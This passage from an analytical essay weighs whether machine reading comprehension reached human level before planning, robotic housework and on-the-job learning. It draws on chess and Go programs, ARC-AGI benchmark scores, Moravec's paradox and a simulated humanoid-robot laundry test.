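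| Physical housework | Laundry in an unfamiliar house | Not by December 2026 | At least 5 years 11 months |

Because the ordering claim puts comprehension before all the other abilities, one early planner is enough to refute it, and the table has two.

### Planners that could not read

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, when no program could reliably answer questions about a children's story. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, two years before systems matched people at marking the words in a paragraph that answer a question. Both programs planned, in the sense used here.

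The obvious reply is that these systems were narrow. Deep Blue could plan chess moves but not everyday activities. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* argues that chess was a poor test of reasoning because a mechanical search with some rules for judging positions was enough. It proposes excluding discoveries by special-purpose systems from its milestones, since these don't necessarily show progress toward general ability.

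Excluding narrow systems is reasonable, but the rule has to apply to reading as well. The DeBERTa model that passed SuperGLUE in January 2021 was also narrow, since it couldn't summarize a letter or hold a conversation. Comprehension can keep that date only if narrow systems count, in which case planning came first by more than two decades.

General-purpose models reached human level on short texts in 2023 at the earliest, less than three years before they did so on ARC-AGI-2. They may have reached it in planning before ARC-AGI-2, since in September 2024 o1-preview solved simple block problems more often than people did. Limiting the comparison to general-purpose models therefore preserves the claim that comprehension came first for short texts, but removes most of the lead. It doesn't support the claim for whole novels, because the systems that might have planned first were also general-purpose.

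Other planners were less narrow than Deep Blue. Since the early 1970s, researchers have built programs that accept any problem written in a formal language of states and actions. The same program can plan how to stack blocks or route parcels, and modern ones solve problems far too large for a person. But they cannot plan the picnic until somebody describes picnics, weather and friends in the formal language.

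If a real planner must work out the problem from an ordinary description, then planning includes comprehension by definition, and comprehension can never come second. The opposite mistake, described earlier, is to count every failure to plan as a failure to comprehend. Language-free puzzles avoid both mistakes. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million adjustable values, trained from scratch, that scored 35.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. It is smaller than GPT-2 and very unlikely to be a good reader. It did much better than the best language models of May 2025, though still worse than the average person.

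The systems that did reach the human average were built on models that could read. What those models learned from text may have helped with the colored grids, or the systems may have done better because developers spent far more money on them, and the record doesn't show which.

### Moravec's paradox and robots

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Evolution has refined vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning is recent and people aren't especially good at it, so a machine has less to match.

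Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, turns this into a forecast. By 30, a person has lived about a billion seconds. If the brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is 10²⁴ operations, and AI companies had already used more than that to train single models. Computing power alone therefore can't explain why machines still fail at things people do easily. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better learning algorithms for those things, and expects machines to reach human level first where they have the most data and where people's algorithms are least impressive. He expects them to reach it in scientific reasoning before perception and movement.

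Under Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox, reading should come early, because people have been writing for only about 5,000 years and machines have trillions of words to learn from. The simpler version, which predicts that whatever feels easy comes late, would put reading near the end. Erdil's version fits the record better and explains why machines could read before they could do laundry. But it also puts chess and mathematics early, so it is little help in determining whether reading comes before planning.

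A robot test supports that part of the forecast. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine leading models control a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine navigated a warehouse perfectly. None got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. The models can explain in writing why porcelain breaks, but in a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once after the researchers told them it was fragile.

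Some of this comes from the control software, much as ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the harness. In another group's test, GPT-6 Astra controlled real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With better control software, the same model succeeded every time and took four minutes, while a person needs a few seconds.

Robots do better at a fixed job. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. This is useful work, but a production line is very different from a stranger's house, where Second Thoughts suggests testing robots on laundry.

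Comprehension's longest and safest lead is over physical work, at nearly six years if we count from SuperGLUE. This lead adds little support for the ordering claim, which depends on which ability came earliest rather than which is taking longest.

### Learning on the job

Cumulative learning has the fewest tests of any item on Russell's list. Most benchmarks start each task with a fresh copy of the model, so they can't detect whether it learned anything from the last one. We could measure this as

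gain from experience = score on task n after doing tasks 1 to n − 1 − score on task n alone

To test whether a model learns on the job, one copy could spend forty days handling complaints for an invented furniture shop, and another copy could start on day forty with only the shop's manual. If the first copy then does no better than the second, it has learned nothing on the job, however well it handles complaints. The tasks would have to build on one another, and the shop would need a few quirks that aren't in the manual.

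ARC-AGI-3 measures learning over a shorter period. Players can use what they discover on one level in the next, and ARC Prize calls the benchmark the series' first formal measure of learning efficiency. The Provider Adapter's success suggests that models learn quickly within a game if they can keep their earlier reasoning. But doing well at one game doesn't necessarily make a model better at the next.

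A few entries on the community leaderboard carry learning from one game to another. One that updates its own adjustable values as it goes scored 63.1 percent in May 2026, and one that rewrites its own instructions and skills scored 20.5 percent in June. In July, an agent that keeps a separate conversation for each game reported 100 percent. These scores don't show whether learning from earlier games helps, because the entries use different models and methods and the scores are self-reported. To measure the gain, someone would have to run the same agent with and without its memory of earlier games.

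In the robot test, each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before it was tested in new rooms and lighting. The laundry results suggest that five runs and some notes were not enough to learn how to grasp a shirt, but here too we would need a score without practice to know how much the practice helped.

Remembering is also only part of what Russell meant, because a system could keep perfect notes for years without inventing a new concept. According to Faisal, ARC Prize hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than new uses of old ones. L has no date yet, so we can't calculate its lead time.
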